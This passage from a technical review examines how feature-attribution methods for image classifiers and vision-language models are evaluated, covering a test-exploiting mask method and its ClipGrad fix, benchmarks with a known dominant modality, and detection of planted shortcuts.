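They then tested whether that score depended on the features behind the original prediction. Working with the unmasked photograph, they looked at the last block of features before the classifier's output layers. They set its channels to zero one at a time, always choosing the channel whose removal hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted class had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with the same channels disabled and calculated

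ρ = insertion score with the channels disabled / ordinary insertion score

A high ρ means the model produced its answer from the masked photographs largely without those channels. For EQO, ρ was 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50, compared with between 36% and 46% for eight existing methods. Disabling the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method, so the choice of channels mattered.

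Zhang and McMillan also ran EQO on an all-black picture 999 times for each network, each time asking for a different class. More than 90% of the time, the result made the network predict the requested class. The replacement colour was not black, so the mask itself could form a pattern that the network recognised.

To prevent this, they constrained the optimisation with a filter called ClipGrad. At each step, ClipGrad blocks any part of the update that would move an activation for the masked photograph further from its value for the original. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original photograph from becoming more active. The table includes both versions and a one-sided version that was less reliable.

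| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Black picture, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 | Black picture, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight existing methods | 0.43–0.49 | 36–42% | – | 0.48–0.57 | 38–46% | – |
| EQO | 0.73 | 79% | 94.7% | 0.85 | 82% | 97.1% |
| EQO, strict ClipGrad | 0.51 | 36% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 42% | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser ClipGrad | 0.57 | 42% | 0.1% | 0.63 | 46% | 0.1% |
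| EQO, one-sided ClipGrad | 0.56 | 42% | 95.2% | 0.60 | 41% | 0.1% |

The strict and looser versions kept a small advantage on insertion and lowered ρ to the level of existing methods. On VGG16, the one-sided version had an ordinary ρ but produced the requested class from a black picture 95.2% of the time, so a single check isn't enough.

EQO's deletion scores on these photographs were worse than those of every other method, so a deletion test would also have raised doubts about it. But insertion and deletion tests can disagree about legitimate methods too. On both networks, Integrated Gradients had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score of all the methods compared.

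These checks are better at exposing a manipulated score than at choosing between ordinary explanations. Grad-CAM and RISE had similar values of ρ, and neither value indicates which map is more accurate. Zhang and McMillan calculated ρ with zero ablation, which they acknowledge can create unnatural states. They rejected mean ablation because it sometimes gave ratios above 100%, and they have not tried activation patching, which would avoid zeros. On a small vision transformer, where they masked patch tokens instead of channels, ρ was 45% for EQO and 47% for AttnLRP, so the check could not separate a method designed to exploit the test from one that wasn't.

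### Models with a known dominant modality

Researchers can avoid judging one explanation by another if they build a model whose behaviour they already know. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired pictures of handwritten digits with short text records that contained a separate, randomly chosen number. One classifier was trained to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text. Both combine the 4-billion-parameter VLM Gemma 3 with a small output network. Because the digit and the number are unrelated, each classifier needs only the input that contains its answer.

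Their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), replaces inputs with generated alternatives instead of black pixels or noise. It works in three steps:

1. One diffusion model proposes edits to the image and another proposes replacement lines of text. CMA searches for a combination that changes the classifier's prediction.
2. It runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited image and text, recording the log-odds v of the original prediction.
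3. It computes an image effect, v(I) − v(∅), a text effect, v(T) − v(∅), and the usual interaction. Here ∅ means that both inputs are edited.

CMA needs the classifier's scores but not its weights or gradients. The table compares it with other methods on 100 inputs for each classifier. EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient or necessary for an answer, and MultiViz analyses the importance of each modality and the interactions between modalities. The last two columns are for a separate test with planted shortcuts.

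| Method | Image share, image classifier | Image share, text classifier | Correct, image classifier | Correct, text classifier | Shortcut AUROC, digits | Shortcut AUROC, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 12.0% | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 97.0% | 0.438 | 0.360 |
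| EAGLE | 55.9% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 93.7% | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| CMA | 87.7% | 4.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 1.000 |

CMA and InterSHAP both identified the dominant modality every time, and InterSHAP's shares were slightly closer to the ideal of 100% and 0%. Input × gradient nearly always rated the image as dominant, so its result of 94.3% on the first classifier is very weak evidence that it can identify the dominant modality. MM-SHAP usually rated the text as dominant.

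All seven methods gave the image a larger share for the image classifier than for the text classifier. A researcher could therefore have used MM-SHAP to compare the two models correctly, but would have been wrong to read 45% as "this model relies more on text."

How a method perturbs the input seems to have mattered a great deal. InterSHAP and CMA replace whole modalities and need only a few combinations. KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP mask many small parts, so they rely mostly on partly masked inputs. This difference may explain why KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP did worse, although the study didn't isolate it.

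### Planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues also trained classifiers to exploit shortcuts. In 2% of the digit pictures, a small marker in the corner indicated the label 0, and in another 2% of the examples, a line in the text revealed the label. In 6% of a set of chest X-rays, a hospital marker indicated "abnormal". For testing, they kept only cases where the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence.

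To detect these shortcut cases, the study compared each prediction's image, text and interaction effects with those of a reference group and measured how unusual the combination was. The AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) shows how well this separated shortcut cases from normal ones. CMA scored 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays, while InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the study gives no reason to prefer CMA for detection. The test sets were also tiny, with at most 15 digit examples or 10 X-rays in each group.

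CMA's main advantage was in locating the shortcut. The region it edited overlapped the planted marker by 97% on digits and 84% on X-rays, compared with 56% and 15% for MultiViz, the next best method. InterSHAP doesn't give a location. But the test favors CMA, because CMA searches for small edits that change the prediction, and each planted marker was a small region whose removal should do that. CMA is also slow, taking 45–71 seconds per input.

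Some shortcuts involve both modalities, and these are much harder to detect. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are left of a blue circle. They trained two copies of MDETR, an older model that links phrases to objects. The first model's training grids also contained red squares in the wrong places, so it had to check positions. In the second model's training grids, every red square was in the right place, so it could just count them. The second model was perfect on grids like its own, but its accuracy fell to 49% on the first model's grids, and to 8% on questions that combined colour and shape with two reference objects.

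Earlier benchmarks lacked this kind of control. CLEVR-XAI, from 2022, also uses generated scenes and marks the objects each question is about. But as Belsare and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish whether the model reached its answer by reasoning about those objects or by using a shortcut.

A gradient-based version of MultiViz placed about 44% of its relevance on the correct objects for both models, so this measure did not distinguish them. MultiSHAP placed 61.6% on the correct objects for the model that checked positions and 68.9% for the one that used the shortcut. It highlighted red squares in the wrong places as well as the right ones. A user would therefore get no warning and might even trust the shortcut model more.

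The results for EMAP and InterSHAP are harder to interpret. Belsare and colleagues criticise EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction between image and text. But counting red squares does require interaction, because the text specifies what to count and the image shows how many there are. They also expected interaction scores to rise as questions mentioned more reference objects, but InterSHAP fell from 0.921 with one object to 0.629 with three. So the score doesn't track the difficulty of the reasoning, but a longer chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily make the output depend more on combining the modalities.

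InterSHAP's perfect result on the digit classifiers is compatible with its failure here. The method can show that a model relies on the image, or on both modalities together, without showing how the model uses them.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a design that could make such tests more informative. It adds a patch to varying proportions of the dog pictures used to train an image classifier, then tests the classifier on pictures of ships with the same patch. As the proportion increased, the classifier misclassified more of these ships. A good explanation should put more weight on the patch as the model depends more on it, which is a stricter requirement than finding a shortcut that completely controls the answer.

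### Missing comparisons

These studies don't settle whether internal methods are better than perturbation methods. The synergy benchmark ranks only internal methods, because Ky and colleagues excluded MultiSHAP and similar methods, which require too much computation for current VLMs. The X-ray benchmark includes both kinds, but their ranking partly depends on the threshold. In the digit experiment, the two best methods were perturbation methods, but MM-SHAP, another perturbation method, did badly.

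None of the comparisons includes activation patching, attention knockout or Amit and colleagues' score based on information decomposition. The digit classifiers would be a good test of that score. The digit and the number are independent, so a correct decomposition would classify all the information about the first classifier's output as unique to the image and give the image a score of 100%.

That independence also makes the digit test easy. Because the test contains no redundancy, a method never has to distinguish a model that uses the photograph of a banana from one that uses the word. Hasić and colleagues' shortcut tests also avoid this difficult case, because the marker conflicts with the remaining evidence. A method that fails these tests will probably have trouble elsewhere, unless the failure comes from its implementation. Passing them is weaker evidence of how a method will perform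 on ordinary VLMs.

The tested models are also simpler than the systems people use. The digit and X-ray classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and the open VLMs in the two benchmarks have at most 12 billion parameters. Hasić and colleagues did run CMA on a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 dermatology cases. The image's share fell from 41.8% in the cases with the shortest descriptions to 16.1% in those with the longest. This drop is plausible, but nobody knows the correct shares.

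Natural shortcuts are also less distinctive than a marker in the corner. *SpurLens* (2025), which automatically searches for misleading cues in multimodal models, associates baby pacifiers with teething toys and graduation caps with diplomas. Such cues may be common in training data, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut can look typical and escape detection. The hospital marker was easy to detect because it raised the image's average share on X-rays from 18.8% to 77.7%. If a model reports a pacifier because of a teething toy, both the real evidence and the misleading cue are in the image, so the image's share might not change.
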